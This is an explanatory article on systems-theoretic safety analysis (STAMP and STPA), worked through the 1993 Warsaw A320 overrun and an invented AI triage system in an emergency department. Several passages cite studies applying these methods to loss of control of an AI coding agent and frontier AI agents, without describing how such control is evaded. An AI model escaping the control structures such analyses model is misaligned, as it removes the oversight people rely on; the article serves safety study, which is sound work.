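# Systems-theoretic safety analysis where people and software share decisions

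## How accidents happen when no part has failed

Systems-theoretic safety analysis is a family of methods for finding out how a system could cause harm or already has. Its central idea is that safety depends on control, which includes who or what may make each decision, what information they use, and how quickly someone can correct a mistake. Engineers developed it for aerospace and industrial plants, but it suits any system in which people and software share decisions. Most older safety engineering starts with a machine's parts and how each can break, which works well when accidents come from broken parts but badly for accidents like the one at Warsaw in 1993.

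### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, came in to land at Warsaw as a storm front crossed the airfield. This account comes from the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). The tower warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in the wind near the ground, and the pilots added about 20 knots to their approach speed, the most their airline's manual allowed. The tower's last wind report implied a light headwind, but by touchdown the aircraft had an 18-knot tailwind, and the limit was 10. The pilot was banking slightly to counter the crosswind, so the right main wheels touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left main wheels touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

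During those nine seconds the aircraft barely slowed. An A320 has ground spoilers (panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway), thrust reversers on the engines, and wheel brakes. Spoilers and reversers could be disastrous in the air, so the designers made the aircraft's automatic systems withhold them until there was evidence of a landing. The reversers needed a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on the shock absorber of each main landing gear, enough to compress it. The spoilers needed the same, or else a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which depended only on how fast the wheels were turning. (Another passage of the report ties all three devices to the shock absorbers, but the technical description of the braking system is explicit that the brakes were different.)

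The left gear carried too little weight, and the tyres were probably aquaplaning. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, got no response and asked his colleague to help. Neither man could override the lock-out on the spoilers and reversers. Those two systems came on once the left gear settled, and the wheel brakes began working about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the end and caught fire. Of the 70 people aboard, the instructor captain in the right-hand seat and one passenger died, 51 were seriously injured and five had minor injuries.

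The investigation found no evidence that the braking logic malfunctioned. The logic blocked the spoilers and reversers in exactly the conditions its designers intended. The closest thing to a defective part was the badly worn tread on three of the four main tyres, which may have helped the aircraft to slide. The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause, said the aircraft's design had influenced those decisions, and asked Airbus to study an emergency override.

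Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, rebuilt the landing as a numerical model so that he could change the logic and other factors one at a time. As flown, the aircraft needed about 3,160 metres to stop. With the rule that Airbus used on its A330 and A340, under which one main gear and the nose gear were enough, it would have needed 2,745 metres. That would have left only 55 metres of runway, and some of the model's inputs were guesses. If the crew had kept airspeed and tailwind within the limits in the airline's manual, the aircraft would have needed about 2,225 metres, and without the skating about 2,350. Leyman had earlier connections with Airbus, which is relevant when he shifts attention from the logic to the speed, but his results still make it hard to identify a single cause. He also calculated that even a perfectly level touchdown at that speed would have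 delayed the braking by about four seconds.

### Reliability is a different thing from safety

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A part fails when it does not do what its specification requires. If the specification is wrong for the situation, the part can be perfectly reliable and still contribute to a fatal accident.

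NASA's Mars Polar Lander was reliable, in that its parts worked as designed, but it was unsafe. When its legs unfolded during the descent, the leg sensors produced stray signals. The engineers expected this noise, and it was not a fault in the legs. But the software developers understood such signals to mean touchdown, so the software shut the engines down as designed while the craft was still in the air, and it crashed. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident.

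Parts can also fail without causing an accident. In an old railway semaphore, a cable holds the signal arm up, and a weight pulls the arm to "stop" if the cable snaps. Bad cables would make the signals unreliable and delay many trains, but the breakages would not cause collisions. Improving reliability can even make accidents worse. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage.

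Safety is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and can't be judged by examining each part alone. Suppose an inspector had reviewed each component of the Warsaw landing a month beforehand. The shock-absorber switches closed under the correct load. The logic matched its specification and kept the spoilers shut in flight. The manual sensibly gave pilots some extra speed against windshear, and touching down on one wheel in a crosswind was apparently ordinary company practice. The inspector might have had concerns about the tyres, but no review of a single component would have shown that the aircraft might be unable to brake for nine seconds.

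The danger came from how those items interacted. At higher speed, the wings produce more lift, which keeps weight off the wheels. At 149 knots, by Leyman's estimate, the runway was carrying only 9.3 tonnes of an aircraft that weighed nearly 59, and compressing both shock absorbers took about 12.6. So the spoilers, which reduce lift, could not open until lift had fallen enough on its own. Someone can see this problem only by considering the switch, the manual and the wing together at that speed.

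### The basic vocabulary

To study such a combination before it hurts anyone, an analyst needs terms that cover pilots, programs and airlines equally. The definitions below apply to any system.

| Term | Meaning | At Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome the stakeholders will not accept, such as death, injury or a wrongly withheld benefit | Two deaths, 56 injuries, a destroyed aircraft |
| Hazard | A state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions | An aircraft on the runway, too fast to stop before the end |
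| Safety constraint | A condition the system must keep to so that a hazard does not arise | After touchdown, enough braking must be available in time to stop on the runway |
| Controller | A person, program or organisation that issues control actions (commands, permissions, instructions) to keep a process within its constraints | The pilots, the braking logic, the tower, the airline |
| Process model | What a controller believes about the state of the thing it controls | Pilots: both main gears are down. Logic: the aircraft has not landed |
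| Feedback | Information that reaches a controller about the state of the process | The bump of the right wheels; signals from the shock absorbers and wheels |
| Control structure | The hierarchy of controllers, control actions and feedback that governs a system | Crew and logic above the brakes, the airline above the crew, regulators above airline and manufacturer |

A hazard is a state of the system itself, and the surroundings determine whether it turns into a loss. At Warsaw, the aircraft overran the runway and hit an embankment. With half a kilometre of flat grass there instead, everyone might have walked away unhurt. "Believes" is a loose word when the controller is a program, because a program's process model is a few stored values and the rules for updating them.

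Safety constraints can also conflict. The A320's designers had to keep the spoilers and thrust reversers from deploying in the air but make them available immediately on the ground. An emergency override would help crews deploy them on the ground, but it would somewhat weaken the protection against deploying them in the air. Leveson gives the similar example of automated train doors, which must stay closed unless the train has stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere if passengers need to escape.

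A thermostat shows how the pieces work as a loop. Its goal is a room at 20 degrees. A sensor reads 18, which is the feedback. The thermostat's process model is now "too cold, boiler off", so it issues a control action that switches the boiler on. The radiators warm up, and the room warms some minutes later. When the sensor reads 20, the thermostat switches the boiler off, but the radiators are still hot, so the room drifts up to 21. Every loop has delays like this one, and a controller that doesn't account for them will overshoot.

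If afternoon sun falls on the sensor, it may read 24°C while the far side of the room is at 16°C, and the boiler stays off. The sensor, thermostat and boiler all work, but the people in the room are cold. The thermostat's process model is wrong because the sensor measures only one patch of wall. At Warsaw, the pilots and the braking logic each had partial feedback about the same aircraft, and their process models conflicted. The bump of the right gear touching down gave the crew the impression that both gears were down, but the left gear was too lightly loaded for the logic to register a landing.

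Feedback can also mislead in a more ordinary way, by confirming the command without showing its result. Leveson describes a US Air Force system with a relief valve and a backup. An operator commanded the main valve to open, and the indicator lights came on. But the lights showed only that power had reached the valve, which had stayed shut. The operator thought it was open and did not use the backup, and the system exploded. A thorough risk assessment had correctly found that both valves were unlikely to fail at once, but it did not account for how the indicator lights were wired.

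### Where the approach came from

In 1997 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who had long worked on nuclear power plant safety, published an influential account of risk management. He described it as a task shared across the levels of a society: legislators at the top, government agencies, industry associations and insurers, company management, technical staff, and the people who run the process. Each level sets limits for the one below and depends on information from it. He also argued that cost pressure pushes organisations towards the edge of safe practice over time.

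His analysis of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people, shows why he wanted so many levels. The ship sailed with its bow doors open because the man who should have closed them was asleep. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, and nobody had fitted an indicator light. The first officer had left the deck early to keep to the schedule, as was common practice. The loading ramp at Zeebrugge did not suit this type of ship, so the crew had pumped in ballast to lower the bow. The car deck had no dividers to hold back water because they would have slowed loading. People in different organisations had made these choices for defensible local reasons, and none of them could see how the choices combined.

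Nancy Leveson, an American engineer who came to safety from computer science, built on this work. She proposed STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, in a 2004 paper and expanded on it in *Engineering a Safer World* (often dated 2012). The model rests on safety constraints, control structures and process models. In STAMP, an accident happens when safety constraints are not adequately enforced. Broken parts still matter, because a snapped cable can leave a constraint unenforced, but they are no longer what every investigation looks for. STPA, a four-step method, uses the same model to find hazards before an accident happens.

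### Chains of events and human error

The more familiar model treats an accident as a chain of events, each triggering the next until someone gets hurt, and prevention means breaking a link. For Warsaw, the chain might run from the windshear warning to the extra speed, the one-wheeled touchdown, the late braking, the overrun and the fire. All of these events happened, but the model gives no rule for deciding where the chain begins or which events to leave out. An investigator could start it years earlier, when someone chose the loads on the shock absorbers.

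Leveson uses the DC-10 to show how much this choice matters. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The pilot landed safely, partly because he had taught himself to steer with the engines alone. The door could be closed improperly while the outside handle showed it as shut, and several bodies, including the National Transportation Safety Board, recommended design changes. The manufacturer blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and settled for a fix that would stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974 a door opened on another DC-10, near Paris, and 346 people died. The US aviation regulator did not order changes that removed the hazard until after this second accident.

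Leveson would have investigators ask why a person's action made sense to them at the time, rather than stop at "human error." Stopping there is tempting because a person's action is often the last visible event before the damage, and because hindsight makes the right choice look obvious. At Warsaw, asking why helps explain the crew's actions. The tower had given them out-of-date wind data. The manual gave a method for correcting the landing distance for icing, but none for the extra speed it permitted in windshear. On the runway, the crew thought both wheels had touched down when only one had.

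Looking for causes beyond the crew's errors does not clear the crew of blame. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation noted that a cockpit display was showing the wind, that the tailwind was well over the limit, and that the crew could still have abandoned the landing. But a table of landing distances or a different rule for the spoilers would help the next crew much more than a finding that this crew erred.

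Investigators can see this without using STAMP. The Warsaw investigators looked well beyond the cockpit, and their recommendations covered the manual, the aircraft, the weather service and the embankment. Leveson accepts that some investigators do this well without her model, and that chains of events suit accidents in which parts break. But she objects, in arguing for her own model, that without it the breadth of an investigation depends on who is on the team.

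### What automated decisions change

When people worked next to the machines they controlled, they got much of their feedback directly. They could feel the vibration and the heat, and a flickering needle showed that both the engine and the gauge were working. Operators using remote controls lost that direct feedback and had only what the designers chose to display. Computers add another step, because the operator instructs a program that operates the machine. If the designers did not foresee a situation, they probably did not foresee what the operator would need to know in it either.

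The program in the middle is also a controller. Someone wrote its process model in advance, often a software engineer working from another specialist's description. Dangerous software faults tend to arise here, and testing a program against its specification will not catch an error in the specification itself. Leveson cites a study by Robyn Lutz of 387 software errors found in testing the *Voyager* and *Galileo* spacecraft. The errors that threatened safety came mostly from requirements that did not match what the system needed and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to everything else, rather than from coding slips. The study covers only two spacecraft, but the Mars Polar Lander and the Warsaw braking logic fit the same pattern.

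When software takes over the work, people supervise the software. They then more often fail to step in when they should, or lose track of which mode the automation is in. A supervisor needs a process model of the work and another of the software doing it.

In a hypothetical emergency department, software ranks arriving patients by urgency and nurses may override the ranking. A man comes in complaining of indigestion. The receptionist enters his age, his pulse and the word "indigestion", which make up the software's entire process model of him. It ranks him low. A nurse who looks up can see that he is grey and sweating, and can move him to the front. But if the waiting room is full and she works from the screen, she has only the same three entries and no reason to override the ranking. Unlike the Warsaw pilots, who knew they needed to brake but had no way to get the spoilers and reversers,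 she has the authority to override the software but may never learn that this patient needs her to use it.

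## Choosing a method and stating what must not happen

A method that looks only for broken parts would not reveal that the nurse might miss the grey, sweating man. But the emergency department's power supply, heart monitors and computer network do break. Different methods suit these two kinds of problem, so an analyst should decide what question to answer before choosing a method.

### What each method is for

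The older methods deal with failures of parts and deviations from the intended design. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst lists a system's parts, the ways each can fail, and the effect of each failure on the whole. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) traces this approach to a 1949 weapons procedure. Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from one unwanted event down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Bell Laboratories developed it in 1961 for the Minuteman missile, where the unwanted event was an accidental launch. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design section by section and considers deviations from what the designers intended, such as too much flow in a pipe or flow in the wrong direction.

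The newer methods look at how a whole system works. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers how control could go wrong in a design. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) does something similar for a written plan, before there is a design. Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) traces how ordinary variations in daily work can combine to cause harm. AcciMap and Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) are mainly for accidents that have already happened.

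| Method | Question it answers | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | If this part fails, what happens to the system? | A list of parts |
| Fault tree | Which combinations of failures could cause this event, and how likely are they? | One unwanted event |
| HAZOP | What happens if the process departs from the designers' intentions? | A detailed design |
| STPA | Which control actions could lead to harm, and why might they occur? | Losses and a model of who controls what |
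| STECA | Does the plan lack a controller, some feedback or a responsibility? | A written concept |
| FRAM | How could normal work add up to harm while every control works as designed? | A description of how people really do the work |
| AcciMap | Which conditions contributed to this accident, from the workplace up to government? | A past accident |
| CAST | Why did the controls in place not prevent this accident? | A past accident |

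Jens Rasmussen's AcciMap puts his idea of risk management across the levels of society into a diagram. The investigator places the accident at the bottom, the physical events and workers' actions above it, then the decisions of companies, then those of regulators and governments, and draws arrows from each cause to its effects. For the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the capsizing would go at the bottom, the sleeping crewman and the first officer's early departure just above it, and the tight schedule and missing indicator light higher up. The diagram makes it hard for investigators to stop at the sleeping crewman. CAST adds a model of who controlled what, which gives them more specific places to look.

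The methods can also be used in sequence. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STECA, STPA and FRAM to an AI coding agent working inside the company that developed it. They rejected fault trees partly because these need an identifiable triggering event, and people might lose control of such a system gradually, without one. They recommend using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, which matches a system's progress from plan to design to daily use. This order is sensible but untested, since they ran all three in parallel.

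A hospital could follow the same order. If it had only a written proposal for the ranking software, it would start with STECA. Once it had a design, it could use STPA, and after some months of use it could study the nurses' actual routines with FRAM. If a patient died, the hospital would use CAST or an AcciMap.

### When a failure-based method is the better choice

Fault trees are very good at the job they were made for. In an example from the original Bell Laboratories study, which Thomas reproduces, a hot-water tank ruptures only if its relief valve fails to lift and the heating fails to shut off. The heating stays on if the temperature device fails to trigger the controller, the controller fails to operate the gas valve, or the gas valve fails to close. So three pairs of failures can burst the tank. The relief valve's failure is in all three, which makes the valve the obvious part to improve.

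If the failure rates are known, the tree also gives a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the relief valve fails 1 time in 1,000 and each of the other three parts fails 1 time in 100. The heating then stays on about 3 times in 100, and the chance of a rupture is about 0.03 × 0.001, or 3 in 100,000. An engineer can use this probability, which STPA alone does not produce, to decide whether a second relief valve is worth buying.

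The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. Engineers originally treated the primary and backup O-rings in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets as independent seals, but low temperature and mechanical pressure affected both, and both failed in the 1986 accident. Software and people pose a different problem. A program does not wear out, so it has no failure rate in the sense that a valve does. Thomas notes that analysts often leave software out of a fault tree or put it in a box labelled "software failure", which does not help the programmer make it safe.

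A failure-based method is the better choice when the concern is hardware, the failure rates are known, and the parts are reasonably independent. FMEA suits a single piece of equipment, although it considers one failure at a time and spends as much effort on harmless failures as on dangerous ones. A fault tree is better for combinations of failures. HAZOP suits a process with clear sections and a clear intended behaviour, such as a chemical plant.

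Traditional methods can also be cheaper, at least for narrow questions such as whether a hospital's backup generator will start. Leveson and Thomas (2018) report in their STPA handbook that STPA found more than the traditional methods in every comparison and cost much less, but they are judging their own method. STPA can produce much more material than a narrow question needs. Carlucci and colleagues modelled only three controllers and seven control actions, and with a language model's help they still generated about 250 loss scenarios, which they then had to condense into a few dozen.

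Choosing one method does not rule out the others. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* counted 11 studies that used fault trees, nine of which also used FMEA, and six studies that used STPA. The emergency department could reasonably use a fault tree for its power supply and STPA for its patient ranking.

### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas divide the method into four steps:

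1. Define the purpose of the analysis: the losses, the system boundary, the hazards and the safety constraints.
2. Model the control structure.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions.
4. Identify the loss scenarios.

Analysts often go back and revise earlier steps as they learn more. In March 2025, SAE International published the method's first cross-industry standard, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). It covers what an analysis must contain, and according to MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), a companion document covers how to do one.

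Every later result traces back to a loss listed in the first step, so a harm left off that list will probably go unexamined. Analysts may be tempted to rush this step because it involves no diagrams and little technical knowledge.

### The triage example

The following figures for the emergency department are invented. An average of ten patients arrive each hour, and 5% are urgent, meaning they will probably come to serious harm unless treatment starts soon. The software scores every patient, and one nurse does all the assessing and overriding.

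On average, then, one urgent patient arrives every two hours, or 12 a day. The nurse has at most six minutes for each arrival, even if she does nothing else. If urgent patients arrive at random, two or more will come in the same hour about 9% of the time, or roughly twice a day.

Because few patients are urgent, accuracy is also a poor measure of safety here. A program that rated every patient as not urgent would be right 95% of the time but would miss everyone who needed help quickly.

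Hospitals are already interested in such software, but the systematic review *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* describes its effect in real departments as poorly understood, with many small studies and no standard measures of success. Triage without software also has problems, so an analysis of the new system should not assume that the old one was safe. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* mentions heavy workloads, human error and differences between nurses' judgements.

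### Whose losses count

Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, finding out what each values, and turning each value into a loss. A hospital patient values staying alive, so one loss is death. The list of losses depends heavily on who counts as a stakeholder. The people who commission an analysis usually own or operate the system, and they can easily end up listing only their own losses.

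*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) has a table of six losses from the use of an AI agent, including lost intellectual property, lost productivity and damage to reputation. The only stakeholder in the table is the AI company. The study is a demonstration of the method, and it notes that a full analysis might add other people's losses, such as compromised national security.

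Carlucci and colleagues also considered only the developer's losses, and they accept that this appears to understate the stakes. They argued that mixing the company's losses with society's would blur the system boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to be useful. That worry is fair for hazards, because a company can act only on what it controls, but it is less convincing for losses. Leveson and Thomas explicitly allow losses outside the designers' control. In their example, the operator of a nuclear power plant cannot control the wind or the location of a nearby city, but deaths in the city still count as losses, and the release of radioactive material is the hazard that the operator can prevent.

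Losses need not be physical either. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) includes discriminatory service among the losses a machine-learning system can cause. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) lists the loss of justice, privacy and a sense of identity, and recommends keeping the list of losses short, usually four to six and never more than ten.

Wrongful denial of a public service is an example of a non-physical loss. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility in a Dutch city. A caseworker makes the final decision. The losses in their analysis include being denied benefits and being unable to contest the decision. Listing these separately makes sense because a person who wrongly loses a benefit but can get the decision reversed within a week is much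 better off than one who cannot find out where to complain. The standard for "wrongful" has to come from the law rather than from Avola's specification, because the programmers may have misread the law.

To avoid relying only on insiders, the researchers consulted municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between citizens and the city, and civil society organisations, as well as city staff. The civil society staff added complaint routes missing from the city's public register of algorithms, including the data protection authority and the courts. They also pointed out that the register did not explain how the city would handle a complaint in practice. But only eight people took part, none as a welfare claimant, and the researchers did most of the hazard analysis themselves after participants helped map the system. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders notice missing complaint routes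 than that they would have written a different list of losses.

For the triage example, three losses are enough:

- **L-1:** A patient dies or suffers avoidable injury.
- **L-2:** A patient unfairly loses access to care.
- **L-3:** People who need emergency care stop trusting the department.

All three fall on people who do not operate the software. The list leaves out harm to staff and to the hospital's finances, which a real hospital might well include. Leveson and Thomas recommend recording deliberate exclusions like these so that a reviewer can dispute them.

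### Where the system ends

Next, the analyst draws the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts that the designers have some control over. This advice is easier to apply to a power plant than to software that affects many people. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), practitioners who considered STPA for machine learning liked starting from losses but disagreed about what the system was. Some would have drawn the boundary around the company's internal processes and others around people's use of the product, and some could not see how to draw a control structure for ecological harm.

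An analyst can set the system boundary by following one patient through the emergency department. The system starts when the patient reaches the reception desk and ends when treatment begins. It includes the software, the receptionist and the nurse, as well as the people and organisations who can change how they work, such as the managers who set staffing levels and the supplier who updates the software. The number of patients who arrive and the severity of their illnesses are outside the boundary because the department cannot control them. It can still control what happens to the queue during a flu outbreak, so that is inside the boundary.

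The boundary is a judgement, and another analyst might reasonably extend it to the ambulance service. Carlucci and colleagues warn that different analysts will produce different boundaries and hazards from the same material. The method does not remove that variation, but writing the choices down lets other people check them.

### Hazards are states, not causes

A well-written hazard names the system, a condition it must not be in, and the losses that could follow. The condition must be one the designers want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas point out that "aircraft in flight" could lead to a crash, but keeping every aircraft on the ground would defeat the purpose of having them. They also advise against the word "unsafe", because "the patient is in an unsafe queue" does not specify what is wrong with the queue.

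For the automatic train doors mentioned earlier, Thomas lists three hazards: the doors close on someone in the doorway, open away from a platform, or keep passengers inside during an emergency. None of these hazards includes a cause such as a broken sensor or a careless guard. The doors are named only because they are the system under study.

The most common mistake is to write down a cause instead of a hazard. In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) give their first hazard as "Clinician relies too heavily on CADx system", where CADx is the diagnostic software. This describes the behavior of one component, the clinician, and is only one possible reason for a wrong diagnosis. The corresponding constraint is that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the software, which doesn't define "too heavily"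 and gives a designer little to build. A better hazard would be "a patient with a treatable disease is not receiving treatment for it." Overreliance could cause that, but so could ignoring a correct result or filing a scan under the wrong name. Hagiwara and colleagues deliberately limited their study to the interaction between clinician and software, which partly explains their wording, but even within those limits the patient's condition would have been a better starting point.

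The Avola analysis has the same problem. Its hazards include "opaque decision logic", which is a reason a caseworker might miss an error. The dangerous state is that an eligible person is without benefits. Treating opaque logic as the hazard leads an analyst to propose more transparency and could lead them to overlook out-of-date records, which would leave eligible people without benefits even if everyone understood the program.

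Hazard lists also grow too long. Leveson and Thomas suggest combining hazards when there are more than about seven to ten. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, which concerns a form of radiotherapy, lists 12, but four are refinements of two others, leaving eight at the top level. A bigger problem is that some entries, such as "mental distress" and "physical injury", are losses rather than hazards. The paper also links the possibility that the new technique does not improve a patient's outcome only to the department's reputation, apparently because none of its four losses covers a patient who gets no benefit from treatment.

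In the triage example, the hazard is that an urgent patient is left too far down the queue. A team could easily fill a page with things that could cause this, such as "software offline", "receptionist mistypes pulse" and "nurse distracted", but these belong in step four.

### Turning hazards into constraints

To get a safety constraint, the analyst inverts the hazard. "Aircraft are too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart." The triage example has three hazards and three constraints:

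| Hazard | Possible losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **H-1:** An urgent patient ranks below less urgent patients | L-1, L-3 | **SC-1:** Every urgent patient must rank above every less urgent patient |
| **H-2:** An urgent patient still has no urgent rank when the time limit passes | L-1, L-3 | **SC-2:** Every urgent patient must have an urgent rank within the time limit |
| **H-3:** A patient goes without care, or waits longer, for a reason other than medical need or order of arrival | L-1, L-2, L-3 | **SC-3:** Only medical need and order of arrival may determine who gets care and when |

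The man with "indigestion" is an example of H-1. A man with chest pain who is ninth in line at the reception desk is an example of H-2. The software has not misjudged him, because nobody has entered his details yet. The time limit runs from his arrival or, if he becomes urgent while waiting, from that moment. Clinicians would have to set the limit, and until they do, nobody can test whether the department meets SC-2.

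H-3 might involve a patient who speaks little of the local language, gives short answers at the desk, and gets a lower score than someone else with the same symptoms. It might also involve a deaf patient who does not hear her name called, so staff record her as having left. The loss to the patient is the same in both cases, although the software plays no part in the second.

Small differences in wording can matter. If SC-1 required only that urgent patients have a high rank, the software could satisfy it by giving everyone a high rank. Constraints should also leave the choice of design open. "The nurse must recheck every patient whom the software ranks low" would commit the hospital to one design before anyone has compared it with the alternatives, and would put most of the extra work on a nurse who has only six minutes per patient.

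Prevention will sometimes fail, so Leveson and Thomas also write constraints for what must happen once a hazard exists. For H-1, the department must detect that an urgent patient ranks too low and move the patient up in time to prevent harm. Carlucci and colleagues add a level for when a loss has occurred. Here, the department would have to treat the injured patient, check whether others in the queue have wrong ranks for the same reason, and correct the problem before relying on the ranking again. The department would use these extra constraints regularly, because even software that missed only one urgent patient in 20 (another invented figure) would rank about four urgent patients a week too low.

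## Drawing who controls whom, from the software to the regulator

In the second step of STPA, the analyst draws the control structure to work out who should be responsible for keeping the three safety constraints in the triage example. Controllers with more authority go nearer the top. Downward arrows show control actions, upward arrows show feedback, and sideways arrows show information passed between controllers when neither directs the other.

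Leveson and Thomas need only one controller, one control action and one controlled process in the drawing before they go on to the third step. They add the rest as the design becomes clearer.

### From responsibilities to feedback

For each safety constraint, the analyst first identifies the controllers' responsibilities, which are what each controller must do so that together they maintain the constraint. Each responsibility needs at least one control action. To use that action at the right moment, the controller needs certain knowledge of the process, called its process model. The analyst works out what this model must contain before asking what feedback would keep it accurate.

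Leveson and Thomas work through the wheel brakes of an airliner. A computer, the brake control unit, is responsible for pulsing the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect one. It is also responsible for braking automatically on landing, so it needs a way to detect that the aircraft has landed, which could be switches that sense weight on the wheels. The crew are responsible for switching the unit off and braking manually if it malfunctions, so they need to be told about its faults. An analyst who had done this for the A320's spoilers could have asked when the signals used to detect a landing might be misleading. That question is easier to think of in hindsight, but the method does at least prompt analysts to write it down.

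A drawing that starts from the existing sensors shows no gaps, even where feedback is missing. Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz gave Leveson and Thomas an example of feedback that no sensor list would include. The rudder pedals in her university's flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals survived in the real aircraft. When a real aircraft brakes to a stop, its nose dips slightly. The simulator did not reproduce this dip, so pilots pressed the pedals harder and for longer than they needed to, which stronger pedals would not have corrected.

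The table below applies the same steps, in the same order, to the emergency department. The arrangement is invented, like the rest of the example. The vendor is the company that supplies and updates the software.

| Controller | Responsibility | Control actions | What it must know | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking software | Put patients in order of urgency (SC-1) | Assign or change a rank | How ill each patient is now | Details from reception, repeat measurements |
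| Nurse | Correct wrong ranks in time (SC-1, SC-2) | Override a rank | Who is more urgent than their rank suggests | Sight of the patients, the ranking and the entries behind it |
| Senior clinician | Keep the queue within the time limit (SC-2) | Suspend the ranking, send the nurse help | Whether the ranking is reliable today and the nurse is keeping up | Number of overrides, length of the queue at the desk and after it |
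| Hospital management | Provide the staff and rules that the constraints need (SC-1 to SC-3) | Set staffing and override rules, accept or refuse updates | Who comes to harm, and who waits longer for non-medical reasons | Patient outcomes, waiting times by patient group, staff reports |
| Vendor | Correct errors in the software (SC-1, SC-3) | Issue updates and warnings | Which patients the software misranks, and why | Overrides and outcomes from hospitals |
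| Regulator | Keep unfit products out of use (SC-1, SC-3) | Approve, restrict or withdraw the product | How the product performs in real hospitals | Incident reports from hospitals and the vendor |

In the diagram, the queue of patients goes at the bottom. The software goes above the queue, and the nurse goes above the software because she can override it. The senior clinician is above both, and management is above the clinician. The vendor goes to one side, higher than the software but with no line to the nurse, because it can change what the software does but has no authority over hospital staff. The regulator is above the vendor. The receptionist mostly supplies the software with information but also controls who enters the queue, because a patient without an entry has no rank.

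The last column lists the feedback that each controller needs, and the next step is to check whether that feedback exists. Suppose the hospital stores every override but never sends any to the vendor. The nurses could correct the same mistake every day for a year while the vendor issued updates that didn't fix it. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that outsourcing software makes this kind of gap more likely because it adds steps between the people who understand the work and the people who write the program.

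### Adding detail by levels

A complete drawing of even one hospital department would be unreadable, so analysts begin with a few broad boxes and split them later. Leveson and Thomas at first treat two or three pilots as one "flight crew". They also start with a single box for the brake control unit, then divide it into a part that decides when to brake automatically and a part that works the hydraulics.

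An analyst could split the emergency department's "ranking software" into a part that scores each patient and a part that sorts the scores into a queue, because the two can go wrong separately. If two patients had identical, correct scores, the sorting part might put them in alphabetical order. That would violate SC-3, which allows only medical need and order of arrival to count, and testing the scores would not reveal it. The analyst can reasonably stop splitting when another split would not change who has to do what to keep a constraint.

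### Software in the middle

The ranking software is a controller when it decides the order of the queue. It is also a controlled process, since the nurse overrides it and the vendor rewrites it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes this dual role as a general feature of systems that contain AI. An AI coding agent, for example, controls the code it changes, and engineers control the agent. An automated car controls its steering and brakes while a driver watches it, and during testing the company supervises the driver.

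All of those levels mattered in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a test car developed by Uber killed a pedestrian crossing the road. The test driver, whose job was to take over in a dangerous situation, had been looking at her phone. If the drawing contains only the car and the driver, she appears to be the whole problem. As Dobbe recounts, the US National Transportation Safety Board identified her role as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and its lack of adequate measures against complacency, which are faults in the loop above her.

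Software can also control the person who supervises it. In *From Silos to Systems*, Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon applied STPA to three AI systems and drew nine control diagrams. One system was a Dutch tool that estimates the likelihood of sepsis in premature babies, so that doctors can order tests early. Although a doctor makes the final decision, the researchers drew the tool as a controller rather than an adviser, because it constrains what doctors do if the hospital requires them to use it.

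Something similar could happen to the triage nurse without any change to the software. If management asked her to justify every override in writing and compared her total with her colleagues', she would still formally have authority over the ranking, but she would probably follow it on most shifts. An analyst who suspects this should draw the control structure twice, once with the nurse controlling the ranking and once with the software controlling the nurse, because the two versions have different hazards.

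### Arrows that are not control

Analysts can easily draw a data-flow diagram by mistake, especially if the hospital's computer department already has one. Such a diagram shows information going from the reception terminal to a database, then to the scoring model, then to the nurse's screen. Its arrows may all be accurate, but it doesn't show who can change the order of the queue, and it omits management and the regulator because no patient data passes through them. A label such as "database update" is a warning sign because it doesn't identify a specific control action, as "override rank" does.

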